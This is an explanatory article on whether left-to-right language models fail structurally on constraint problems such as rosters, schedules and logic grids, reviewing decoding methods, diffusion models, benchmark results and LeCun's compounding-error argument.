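# Do next-token language models have structural limits on problems with global constraints?

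## What global constraints are and how language models write answers

A global constraint is a condition on a whole answer that nobody can check by looking at only one part. A hospital roster has many of them. Every shift needs enough nurses, and no nurse may work too many nights, so each entry limits what the others can be. Timetables, machine schedules and newspaper logic puzzles have global constraints too. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make more mistakes on such problems as the problems get harder. Most of these models write a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. Researchers disagree about whether the increase in mistakes comes from this way of writing, the training, the lack of written working, or how little an outside procedure can inspect and change while the model writes. Telling these explanations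 apart requires a fairly exact account of the problems and of how a language model produces an answer.

### Variables, values and constraints

Computer scientists treat these tasks as constraint satisfaction problems. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) defines such a problem as a set of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints, which are relations that specify which values the variables can take together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

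Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each fill one of three slots in a row. The two clues are that Ann is not last and that Ben comes directly after Cal. The slots are the variables and the people are the values. Of the six possible orders, only Ann–Cal–Ben and Cal–Ben–Ann have Ben directly after Cal. The second has Ann last, so the only answer is Ann, Cal, Ben.

If we fill the slots from the left, starting with Ben is a visible mistake because Cal can no longer stand in front of him. Starting with Cal breaks no clue immediately, because Ann is not last yet and the second slot is still free for Ben. But Ben has to take that slot, which forces Ann into last place. The mistake is made at the first entry but doesn't break a clue until the third. Rossi and colleagues use the term "local inconsistency" for a partial answer that satisfies every constraint that applies so far but belongs to no solution.

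A solver is a conventional program that searches for an assignment satisfying stated constraints. Two standard methods are to backtrack, which means undoing an earlier choice after reaching a dead end, and to rule out impossible values before guessing. Ruling out values is enough to solve the three-slot puzzle. Ann cannot be last, and neither can Cal, because Ben must be behind Cal. That leaves Ben last, Cal second, and Ann first.

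(Constraint programmers also use "global constraint" in a narrower sense, for a relation over a whole sequence of variables that usually comes with its own fast algorithm. The rule that all the people must be different is the textbook case. Rossi and colleagues concede that the narrower term has no clear definition.)

Some problems require only a feasible answer, meaning one that satisfies every constraint, while others require the best feasible answer. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both kinds. Its nurse-rostering task requires only feasibility. Its job-shop task is an optimisation problem in which each job is a sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a set time. The goal is to find the schedule that finishes earliest. A job-shop schedule can obey every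 rule and still be a poor answer, unlike an answer to a logic puzzle with only one solution.

The number of candidate answers grows exponentially because each new variable multiplies it. If n variables can each take d values, there are dⁿ combinations, so thirty yes-or-no choices give more than a billion and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The number grows even faster in logic-grid puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of these puzzles, in which each puzzle has N houses and M attributes (name, drink, hobby and so on), and each value of an attribute belongs to exactly one house. That allows (N!)^M grids, where N! is the number of ways to order N things. Three houses with four attributes make 1,296 grids, and six houses with six attributes make roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

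A large puzzle is not necessarily hard, though, because a chain of forced deductions can rule out an enormous number of possibilities, as in the small example above. Lin and colleagues therefore also run a solver called Z3 on each puzzle and count its conflicts, the times it reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, while those with many require trial and error, which is poorly suited to writing an answer once, in order.

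### Writing one token after another

An autoregressive model, also called a next-token model, writes a text one token at a time, each conditioned only on what stands before it. The probability of a whole text x is then a product:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. Each of these probabilities also depends on the prompt.

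This formula does not limit which distributions of answers a model can produce, because it is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give this as the first defence of next-token models, since for any distribution of answers, some next-token predictor produces it exactly. For the three-slot puzzle, that predictor gives Ann a probability of 1 in the first slot, but to do so it must in effect have solved the puzzle before writing anything.

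A real model is less certain. Suppose one spreads its probability over four of the six orders like this:

| Order | Probability | Clue it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Cal, Ben | 0.40 | none |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | 0.30 | Ann is last |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 0.25 | Ben is not directly after Cal |
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 0.05 | Ben is not directly after Cal |

The output depends on how a program picks tokens from these probabilities. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it gives the right order 40% of the time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it starts with Cal (0.55 against 0.45 for Ann) and produces the wrong order, "Cal, Ben, Ann", even though the right order is the most probable of the four. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable beginnings and extends all of them. If that number is two, it keeps both Cal and Ann after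 the first step. After the second step, "Ann, Cal" is the most probable beginning, and the search ends with the right order.

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, describe greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable text, which it may not find. At every step, greedy decoding makes a commitment, meaning that it fixes part of the answer in a form that later steps cannot change. In the example, it commits to Cal because the probabilities of two wrong orders, added together, make Cal the most probable choice.

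### Filling blanks in any order

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text. The best-known early large-scale example is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

During training, a program takes a text, picks at random what share of its tokens to hide, and replaces those tokens with a special blank symbol. For each blank, the network then gives a probability to every possible token. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token, averaged over the blanks. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident wrong guess adds a lot. Because the blanks can fall anywhere, the network has to learn to complete "blank, blank, Ben" as well as "Ann, blank, blank".

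To write an answer, a decoding program starts with the prompt followed by blanks. In each decoding step, the network gives token probabilities for all the blanks at once. The program then chooses one or more blanks, puts a token in each, and leaves the rest for the next step. Any-order generation means filling positions in an order chosen during writing.

The program usually chooses the next blank by confidence. It scores each blank by the probability of its likeliest token, by the gap between the two likeliest, or by how concentrated the probabilities are, and fills the blank with the best score. For the four orders in the table, the likeliest token is Cal in the first slot (0.55), Cal in the second (0.40) and Ben in the third (0.65). Under the first score, the program therefore writes Ben in the third slot. Two orders remain possible, and the program completes the likelier one, Ann–Cal–Ben.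 It reaches this order without keeping any alternatives, although left-to-right greedy decoding went wrong with the same probabilities.

That small success depends on the greedy choice of tokens. If the program sampled instead, it would again produce the right answer 40% of the time, whichever slot it filled first. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) states that, in general, sampling gives the same distribution of answers in every order as long as the model's predictions are consistent with one another. The success also depends on filling one slot per step. If the program had filled the first two slots together, each with its most likely token, it would have written Cal twice, because choices within a single step are made independently.

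Choosing the order by confidence also does not reliably find a good one. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) concludes that it can favour premature shortcuts over the steps on which the reasoning depends. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, find that on programming tasks large masked diffusion models decoded by confidence produce code structurally close to what they produce from left to right. On these tasks, the decoding therefore makes little use of the models' freedom to write in any order.

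*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) explains that in standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the program has filled it in. Changing it requires remasking, which turns the filled position back into a blank so that the program can fill it again. LLaDA's standard decoding is also called "low-confidence remasking", but the term means something different there. At each step, the program makes a provisional guess at every blank and immediately blanks out the guesses in which the model has least confidence. This determines which blanks to fill next but does not correct mistakes in tokens kept from earlier steps.

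### Working, answers and what a program can see

So far the models have used direct answering, which means writing the answer straight away, with no room for trial and error. A scratchpad, or chain of thought, is working that a model writes before its final answer. It changes the three-slot puzzle a good deal for a left-to-right model. The model can write "try Cal first", work out that Ann would end up last, write that this fails, and try Ann. It cannot erase the failed attempt, but the final answer comes later and need not repeat it. With a scratchpad, a wrong early token commits the model only if the model goes on to rely on it.

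Comparisons between models have to account for whether a model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Lin and colleagues ask models to write out their reasoning before the finished grid. Jeon and colleagues compare two 8-billion-parameter models by having each write the solution with one token per cell, so that every token sets the value of one variable. A failure in the second setting is weak evidence about how a model performs when it can reason in writing first.

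The inference interface is what a procedure running a trained model can read and change while building an answer. With an autoregressive model, the procedure can read probabilities for the next token and add that token to the end. It can extend several texts in parallel, as beam search does, but to change the first position in any of them it must discard and rewrite everything after it. With a masked diffusion model, the procedure can read probabilities for every blank in a partial answer and can fill or blank out any position. Jeon and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the inference interface, and propose averaging the model's confidence over the remaining blanks to decide when to search further or revise.

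### Four choices that usually come together

"Next-token prediction" can refer to at least four different things, and an argument about one of them often slides into a claim about another.

The factorisation is how a model splits the probability of a whole text into smaller probabilities. The autoregressive formula above runs from left to right, but it could also run from right to left or in any other order.

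The causal attention mask is a feature of the network. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that compute a list of numbers for each token by drawing on the lists of other tokens, a process called attention. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When such a model reads "Ann is not last. Ben comes directly after Cal", its representation of the first clue cannot reflect the second, though later positions can draw on both. The mask is used mainly for speed, because it lets the model store earlier results and reuse them for each new token. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) removes the mask but still writes from left to right. Each time its model adds a token, it recomputes the whole text so far, letting every token draw on every other. This works, though more slowly, and the model is still a next-token predictor.

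The training objective is what training rewards. In ordinary next-token training, called teacher forcing, the model is given the true text up to some point and predicts the next token. When it writes, it is given its own earlier tokens instead, including any mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan say critics routinely conflate training with writing, although a model can fail in either phase for different reasons. The objective can also change without changing the writing order. For example, He and colleagues train models to predict several later tokens as well as the next one, but those models still write from left to right.

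The loss used in masked diffusion equals the autoregressive loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens, a known result that Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) set out in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*. Three tokens, for example, have six possible orders, and a standard model trains on only one. They then trained a model on this any-order loss with a causal mask, applied to the tokens in whatever order they arrive. So a model with a causal mask does not have to write left to right, and masked diffusion can use such a model.

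Finally, the decoding procedure is the program that turns a trained model's probabilities into text. The same autoregressive model can use greedy decoding or beam search. With a masked diffusion model, the procedure also determines which blank to fill next. If it always fills the leftmost blank, a model trained on all orders writes from left to right, like an autoregressive model.

Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* that most modern language models combine the autoregressive factorisation with causal attention. These models normally also use next-token training and left-to-right decoding. When such a model puts Cal in the first slot, the wrong answer looks the same whether the model never learned to look ahead, had no room to work the puzzle out, or gave the right order the highest probability but missed it because of greedy decoding. The answer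 alone therefore doesn't show which of these choices, if any, caused the failure.

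## How often models satisfy every constraint, and what model size changes

A model's score on constraint problems depends heavily on whether it can write out working before it answers. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Sudoku-style grid puzzles, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without its thinking mode, in which the model first writes a long scratchpad. In single attempts, the model solved 27.3% of the puzzles with thinking on and 0.3% with it off. Tools also matter, because a model that can run code can use a solver to do the search.

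Most published scores come from models that write at least some working, so they are weak evidence about direct answering. (One exception is ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of logic grids that Jeon and colleagues have models fill in directly.)

### Logic grids of increasing size

Lin and colleagues built ZebraLogic with a program that lets them control puzzle difficulty. The program picks the attributes, fills in a grid at random, and lists every clue true of that grid. It then deletes clues one at a time, while a solver checks that the remaining clues still allow only one solution. The 1,000 puzzles have two to six houses and two to six attributes, with 40 puzzles of each size. The median number of clues across all the puzzles is nine.

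The puzzles fall into four tiers by the number of possible grids: Small (under a thousand), Medium (up to a million), Large (up to ten billion) and X-Large. Lin and colleagues' second measure of difficulty is the Z3 conflict count, averaged over 32 runs per puzzle. Each language model sees one solved example, then must write its reasoning and the finished grid without tools, and it gets credit only if the whole grid is correct.

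| Model | All (%) | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.9 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

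GPT-4o solved 317 puzzles, of which 256 were Small and only six were Large or X-Large. Most models struggled on puzzles with more than about ten million possible grids or 20 conflicts. DeepSeek-R1 and o1, which are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to write long scratchpads, did much better. The o1 score is slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs.

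### Size, repeated attempts and longer working

The three Llama models belong to one family, so they give a fairly clean comparison of sizes. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters doubled accuracy on Small puzzles and raised it from almost zero to 22.5% on Medium ones. On the 200 Large puzzles, the largest model solved three more than the smallest. No Llama model solved an X-Large puzzle. Scoring whole grids may hide some progress, since the share of correct cells across all puzzles rose from 13.7% to 45.8%.

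Repeated sampling helped more, but only with a reliable way to choose among the answers. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles with a single answer. When Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers per puzzle, at least one was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, close to o1-preview's 71.4%. GPT-4o could therefore often produce the right grid but was unlikely to do so on a given attempt. On X-Large puzzles, 128 attempts found the right grid only 7% of the time. Choosing an answer by majority vote over 32 samples reached only 38.0%, and using a second model trained to rate answers reached 33.9%. For logic grids, a program could pick out the right answer if someone first translated the clues into a form it could read.

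The largest gains accompanied longer reasoning. On average, o1-preview used 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o used 544 reasoning tokens. On puzzles with fewer than 20 Z3 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict, but its total levelled off above 30 conflicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached its maximum reasoning capacity at that point. But the comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of length, because OpenAI also trained o1-preview differently. Telling GPT-4o to find and correct its mistakes raised its accuracy from 31.7% to 33.0%, and a second round lowered it to 32.1%.

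### Newer models

ZebraLogic has since become much less useful for comparing strong models. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, led the official leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists 97.3% for Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking and 95.0% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. All three models are from 2025. A model with only 24 billion parameters reached 97.9% when a solver did the search.

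A score of 97.3% leaves 27 of the 1,000 puzzles unsolved. Even if all 27 were X-Large, the model would have solved 86.5% of that tier, compared with 0.5% for GPT-4o. Both models generate one token at a time, so the near-zero scores of early 2025 did not reflect a fixed limit on autoregressive models, at least not on those that write out their working.

Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which scored 95.0%, has no separate thinking mode but still writes long answers, so its score doesn't show that a model can do well without reasoning at length. On a different benchmark, *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 6,701 tokens per answer from this model on the smallest problems and nearly 10,000 on the largest. That is more than o1-preview wrote on ZebraLogic.

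Models from 2026 still fail often on harder sets. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates constraint problems and checks the answers with solvers. GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% on the easy set and 66.9% on the hard one, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5%. Pati and colleagues ran models both with and without a Python environment containing solvers, so these headline scores alone do not measure unaided reasoning. The generator is also meant to keep producing difficult problems as models improve, so a drop on the hard set is partly by design.

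### Feasible answers and best answers

Answers to optimisation tasks, unlike answers to logic grids, can be judged separately on whether they are feasible and how good they are. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 200 such tasks, 20 in each of ten areas of business planning. A language model wrote the tasks as short business scenarios, and Tso and colleagues kept only those for which the Gurobi solver found an answer and proved it optimal. The models had reasoning switched on but no solver, and each had one attempt per task. A program then checked every constraint.

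GPT-5.2-pro produced feasible answers to 65.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 to 64.0%. The rates for the other four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranged from 44.5% to 50.5%. Size predicted the ranking poorly, since the small o4-mini matched Claude Opus 4.5 at 50.5%.

Tso and colleagues scored the objective quality of each feasible answer as 100% minus its percentage gap to the optimum. If the cheapest possible plan costs $100 and a model's plan costs $105, the quality is 95%. GPT-5.2-pro's feasible answers averaged 95.2%. They conclude that feasibility is the main bottleneck, because a model that satisfies every constraint usually also finds a good answer.

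If an answer must be within 0.1% of the optimum, finding a feasible answer and optimizing it look about equally difficult. GPT-5.2-pro broke a constraint on 35% of the tasks, gave a feasible answer outside that margin on 34.5%, and met the standard on the remaining 30.5%. The case for treating feasibility as the main difficulty rests on the consequences of each kind of failure. A feasible answer about 5% worse than the best is often still useful, but a roster that leaves a shift uncovered may not be. However, getting within 5% is less impressive than it sounds, because simple methods often do so once they have a feasible answer, as Tso and colleagues point out. The tasks on which a model finds a feasible answer are also probably the easier ones.

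The four areas closest to scheduling and rostering gave very different results:

| Area | What the model decides | Feasible, average of six models (%) | Feasible, GPT-5.2-pro (%) | Within 0.1% of the optimum, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop scheduling | start times and machines for operations | 76.7 | 95.0 | 34.2 |
| Shift scheduling | who works which shift | 70.8 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| Project planning | when each task starts and finishes | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
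| Crew assignment | how many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each area has only 20 tasks, so a five-point difference for one model is a single task. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. When models made mistakes in shift scheduling, they typically broke rules about fatigue and rest between consecutive shifts.

In project planning, most of the mistakes consisted of giving tasks too little time. Tso and colleagues think the models systematically misunderstood how durations worked in these problems. An unclear task description could have contributed, given that models from three companies made the same mistake on nearly every task. If we leave out project planning and crew assignment, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility rises from 65.0% to 80.6%. So a good part of the headline failure rate may come from misreading the problem, which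 would be a different difficulty from keeping many decisions consistent. (Whether models stick to stated constraints is also the subject of *SCHEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of scheduling problems in ordinary language.)

Jiang and colleagues found a very different balance between feasibility and optimality. Their benchmark, NLCO, covers 43 optimisation problems, including routing, packing and scheduling, with 50 instances of each problem at each of three sizes. The models may not write code or call a solver. Some of the models appear both with and without reasoning:

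| Model | Feasible, small → large (%) | Optimal, small → large (%) | Tokens per answer, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4 → 48.9 | 38.7 → 7.8 | 3,328 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 90.7 → 69.4 | 69.9 → 25.5 | 12,351 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8 → 52.7 | 42.8 → 7.9 | 2,009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 72.1 → 31.1 | 4,019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98.7 → 92.9 | 88.2 → 54.1 | 19,403 |
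| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 98.9 → 95.5 | 90.9 → 57.2 | 16,646 |

On NLCO, GPT-5.1 almost always satisfied the constraints, even on large instances, but found the best answer only 57.2% of the time, so optimality was the harder part. o4-mini satisfied every constraint 50.5% of the time on ConstraintBench and 92.5% of the time on NLCO's large instances, so the difference between the benchmarks isn't only due to which models were tested. One likely reason is that NLCO uses standard problems, many of them from public libraries, while ConstraintBench adds one-off rules such as a ban on opening two particular facilities together. A feasibility rate depends as much on the choice of problems as on the model.

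Reasoning seems to matter more than size in these results. With reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the far larger Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote short answers, at every instance size. Jiang and colleagues found that as the token budget grew, the share of feasible answers rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share of optimal answers rose more slowly, to a much lower level.

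Performance also depended on the kind of objective. GPT-5.1 found the optimum for 77% of problems with a linear objective, such as total cost, but for only 56% of those where the worst part of the answer determines its value. Minimising the finishing time of a whole schedule is a problem of the second type, because a single late operation can delay the whole schedule.

### Training a small model on schedules

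The results so far compare models whose training differs in many undisclosed ways. *Starjob* (Abgaryan, Cazenave and Harutyunyan, 2025) changed the training of one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When the researchers first gave it job-shop problems described in words, it usually explained how one might solve them instead of writing a schedule, and rewording the prompt did not help.

They then generated about 130,000 random problems, most with between two and twenty jobs and machines. They ran Google's OR-Tools solver on each problem for up to 300 seconds, then trained the model to predict the solver's schedules token by token. Training took about 70 hours on one graphics card.

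They tested the result on two standard sets of job-shop problems of up to 1,000 operations. The model wrote 20 schedules for each problem, and a program discarded the infeasible ones and kept the shortest of the rest. These schedules were on average 21.7% longer than the best known on one set and 22.1% longer on the other. The corresponding averages were 43.0% and 45.4% for the best simple dispatching rule, which picks the next operation by a fixed priority, and 29.5% and 37.5% for L2D, an earlier neural network built for scheduling.

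The model was the same size and wrote from left to right both when it failed and when it succeeded, so neither property can explain why it produced no schedules at first. The results do not show how often a single attempt was feasible, because the program needed only one feasible schedule out of 20. A schedule 22% longer than the best known also leaves a lot of room for improvement.

For each operation, the model writes out the start time, duration and finishing time as a sum, such as "183+29 -> 212". When Abgaryan and colleagues left out these sums, the schedules were often infeasible. The sums include working in the answer itself, without a separate scratchpad, and later entries can use the finishing times already written.

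### Many simple constraints at once

Scheduling can be hard both because many constraints have to hold at once and because finding an answer that satisfies them can take a lot of search. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) mainly studies the first difficulty. Vasileva asked 15 models to write short texts under one to twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden letter, or sentences of increasing length. She removed combinations known to conflict and used programs to check every constraint. The prompts did not ask the models to reason first.

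If the failures are independent, the chance of satisfying every constraint is the product of the individual chances:

P(all k constraints) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy all eight constraints in a problem only 43% of the time. At 95% each, it would satisfy all eight 66% of the time. Small changes in reliability on each constraint therefore make a large difference when many constraints have to hold at once.

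Vasileva found a similar decline. The average pass rate for a single constraint fell from about 72% alone to 41% among eight constraints, and models satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between failing one constraint and failing another (0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together).

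The pooled averages do not fit the formula, though. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. This is probably because the average mixes models of very different ability and constraints of very different difficulty, so a few strong models or easy combinations supply most of the successes. The formula is more useful for explaining why the curve falls so steeply than for predicting success from the overall average.

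The decline does not occur because prompts with more constraints contain harder ones. Vasileva measured how difficult each constraint was by itself and found that the mix of difficulties did not change significantly as the number of constraints grew. The order of the constraints in the prompt also made almost no difference.

With each added constraint, structural constraints, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, lost about twice as much of their original pass rate as lexical ones, such as banning or requiring a word. This fits the idea that global constraints are especially fragile, since a program can check for a forbidden word one word at a time but has to read the whole text to count its sentences. One exception is a ban on repeating any pair of neighbouring words, which also applies to the whole text but held up well.

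The two Llama 3.1 models in the study performed almost equally well despite their difference in size. The 70-billion-parameter version satisfied every constraint in 11.6% of its texts and the 405-billion version in 12.4%. Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan first did not help the models handle more constraints. Letting them revise their answer, or taking the best of five attempts, typically helped them handle one or two more.

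### What a falling curve can show

Lin and colleagues took the decline in accuracy on ZebraLogic to suggest "inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". But accuracy can fall with problem size for reasons unrelated to how language models generate text.

Larger puzzles are also harder for solvers. Logic-grid puzzles are NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, so any method with a fixed amount of computation per problem should eventually start to fail. The number of conflicts that make the Z3 solver backtrack can help test whether the amount of search explains a model's failures. It would be a poor explanation if the model failed on large puzzles that Z3 solved without backtracking. On ZebraLogic, however, conflicts generally increase with grid size, so the effects of size and search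 are hard to separate.

The solver Gurobi found an optimal answer to every task in ConstraintBench and proved it was optimal, so ordinary search can solve these problems. Their difficulty can explain why a model needs more computation on some tasks than on others, but not why it fails on problems that a solver can solve.

Vasileva's results point to a second reason, which is that small errors accumulate. A logic grid with six houses and six attributes has 36 cells. If each cell independently had a 99% chance of being right, the whole grid would be right only about 70% of the time, even if the model were as accurate per cell as on smaller grids. Real errors are not independent, because putting one person in the wrong house displaces another, but larger answers still give the model more chances to go wrong.

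Larger problems also take longer to read and work through. The problem descriptions in NLCO range from 190 words to more than 10,000, and in 12.6% of failures the model reached the token limit without a solution. A drop in accuracy could therefore reflect misread instructions or a token limit that was too low.

Comparisons that hold the problems fixed and change one thing about the model are more informative. On ZebraLogic's largest puzzles, adding parameters did not improve the Llama models' results, which is the closest any of these results comes to a ceiling. On NLCO, switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's feasibility on large instances from 78.5% to 92.9%. After training on solved examples, the small Llama model went from producing no usable schedules to producing feasible ones with 1,000 operations. But in all three cases the models wrote from left to right both before and after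 the change, so these comparisons don't measure how much the writing order contributes.

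## The view that writing left to right causes the failures

Some prominent critics of language models blame left-to-right generation, which none of those comparisons changed. A left-to-right model chooses an early token before computing what that choice implies for the rest of the answer, and it cannot go back and change the token. In the three-slot puzzle, a model that answers directly and wrongly starts with Cal has to fill the other slots around that mistake, whereas a person working in pencil could erase the name.

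Larger problems make this worse. In a hard Sudoku, the digit in the first blank may depend on deductions that run through the whole grid. A model that writes the grid row by row has to produce that digit first, with only the clues to go on. The last few blanks are easy because only one digit fits. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues add in *Thinking into the Future* that every token gets the same amount of computation, one pass through the network, however difficult it is. They also object that next-token training forces the model to commit to one choice at each step, so it can't explore several plausible continuations. If they are right, a larger model may guess the first digit better, but it still can't correct a bad guess.

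### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave this view its best-known mathematical form. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

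If e is 0.001, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37%, and a 4,000-token answer about 2%. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, so the dispute is over whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. The Harvard slide did not mention independence. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that by September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors".

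Independence is arguably the least important of the three. If e is the chance that a token ruins an answer that was still fine up to that point, the chance of a correct answer is exactly the product of the (1 − e) terms, whether or not errors are independent. On constraint problems, these terms usually aren't equal. For example, the model from the first section spread its probability over four orders of Ann, Ben and Cal. When a program samples from it, the first token ruins the answer 55% of the time. If the first token is right, the second ruins the answer 11% of the time, and the third never does. The product is 0.45 × 0.89 × 1, or 40%, which is the probability the model gave to the right order. Nearly all the risk is at the start, because the early choices force the later ones. The example therefore supports the worry about early commitments, but not the claim that accuracy falls exponentially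 with length.

The assumption that errors are never repaired matters more. It holds for direct answers, but not for a scratchpad, where a model can abandon a wrong step. Miranda proposes treating the model as either on track or off track, with a chance e of going wrong and a chance r of recovering at each step. The probability of being on track then settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e at 0.001 and r at 0.01, it settles at about 91%. Miranda suggests testing whether this formula or the one without recovery better fits systems that combine a language model with a program that checks its steps, but reports no results yet.

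The NLCO results in the previous section allow a rough test of this view. On large problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning wrote 4,019 tokens per answer on average and satisfied every constraint 78.5% of the time. If any single error made an answer fail, that would imply about one error per 16,600 tokens. With reasoning switched on, the model wrote 19,403 tokens per answer, and the same error rate would predict that only 31% of answers satisfied every constraint, but 92.9% did. The reasoning mode may also make fewer errors per token, but if it repaired none of them, it would have to make about a sixteenth as many to explain the result.

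Training may determine how well a model repairs its errors. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) says that models trained with teacher forcing never learn to handle errors that compound as they write. It says reinforcement learning fixes this by training models on their own outputs. If so, part of what LeCun attributes to the writing order is due to training.

### Scoring and revising whole answers

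LeCun's proposed alternative is an energy-based model, which outputs a single number, the energy, that measures how badly an answer fits a question. To solve a problem, a program starts with a candidate answer and keeps changing it to lower the energy. It can change any part of the answer until the search ends.

Revision gets rid of the problem of early commitment, but the search can get stuck. For the three-slot puzzle, the energy could be the number of broken clues. Suppose the search starts from "Cal, Ben, Ann", which breaks one clue, and each step swaps two people. Of the three possible swaps, two lead to orders that also break one clue, and the third leads to an order that breaks both. A search that accepts only improvements would therefore stop at this wrong answer, which is called a local minimum. To get out, it has to accept a swap that doesn't help immediately. Swapping Cal and Ann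 gives "Ann, Ben, Cal", which still breaks one clue, and swapping Ben and Cal then gives the right order.

Here we wrote the energy by hand. Learning one from examples is harder, because a network could fit the training examples perfectly by giving every answer an energy of zero. Training must also keep the energy of wrong answers high. One way is to show the network wrong answers, but LeCun says in the interview that the number required becomes gigantic when there are many possible answers. Next-token models avoid this difficulty because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising the probability of the right token lowers the total probability of the others. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that a model that scores whole sequences would need a sum over every possible sequence to turn its scores into probabilities.

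This is one reason energy-based models are rare in language modelling. *Transformers Energized* describes a version of the Transformer that predicts each token by lowering an energy in several steps. This version needed about ten times as much computation as an ordinary Transformer to predict text equally well, although its results improved slightly faster as computation increased.

In the interview, LeCun describes a system that would search over internal representations of the answer rather than strings of text. It would adjust a representation until its energy was low, then pass it to a simple autoregressive decoder that turns it into words. His alternative would therefore still write its answers one token at a time. His main objection is that current models write without first planning the answer, which is a narrower complaint than objecting to the writing order itself.

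### Results on Sudoku-Extreme

Much of the recent evidence for this view comes from one set of puzzles, Sudoku-Extreme. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* because the common Sudoku datasets were too easy. They measured difficulty by how often a fast Sudoku solver had to backtrack. The average was 22 times per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme and 0.45 on Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles.

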